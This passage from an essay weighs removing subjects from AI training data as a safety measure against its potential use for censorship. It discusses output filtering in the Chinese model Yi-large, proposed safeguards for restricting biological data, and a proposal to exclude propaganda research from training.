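The example is weaker than it looks, because Chinese developers don't seem to rely on removal alone. Ball and Hackemann report that the Chinese model Yi-large suppressed critical content by filtering its answers as it generated them. The filter would have had little to suppress if the developer had kept such content out of the model. Developers may use both methods as a precaution, but the filtering at least suggests that cleaning the data isn't enough.

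The example also raises the objection that a government with the power to ban subjects from training could use that power to censor. In a paper that won an award at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, Ball and Hackemann argue that methods for making AI safe, including removing content from the data before training, can equally be used for censorship. They want better tests for censorship and a way for users to find out what a system withholds, but they don't conclude that researchers should abandon these methods. They also worry about a few companies or governments controlling the main AI systems.

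Removing data would be harder for users to notice than most other forms of control. When a chatbot refuses to discuss a massacre, the user learns that the subject is forbidden. A model trained on data that omits the massacre may answer related questions fluently without mentioning it, giving the user no reason to look elsewhere.

Supporters of restriction can reply that societies already keep some knowledge from general circulation without becoming dictatorships, and that safeguards can limit the power to restrict. The biological plan includes narrow written definitions, a neutral board, appeals and regular review. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a version of the proposal published in *Science*, argues that almost all data should stay open. A law could also require the government to publish its list of banned subjects, with reasons, so that users would know which subjects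 had been left out of their chatbot's training data.

These safeguards would work less well for psychology, because a court would struggle to decide whether, say, a history of wartime propaganda counts as research on framing. Skladany expects the list to grow as research advances. In the United States, a ban on training with lawfully published research would probably also face a free speech challenge. The research he wants to exclude explains how governments use fear, repetition and social pressure to win support, so excluding it would make chatbots worse at explaining propaganda to its targets.
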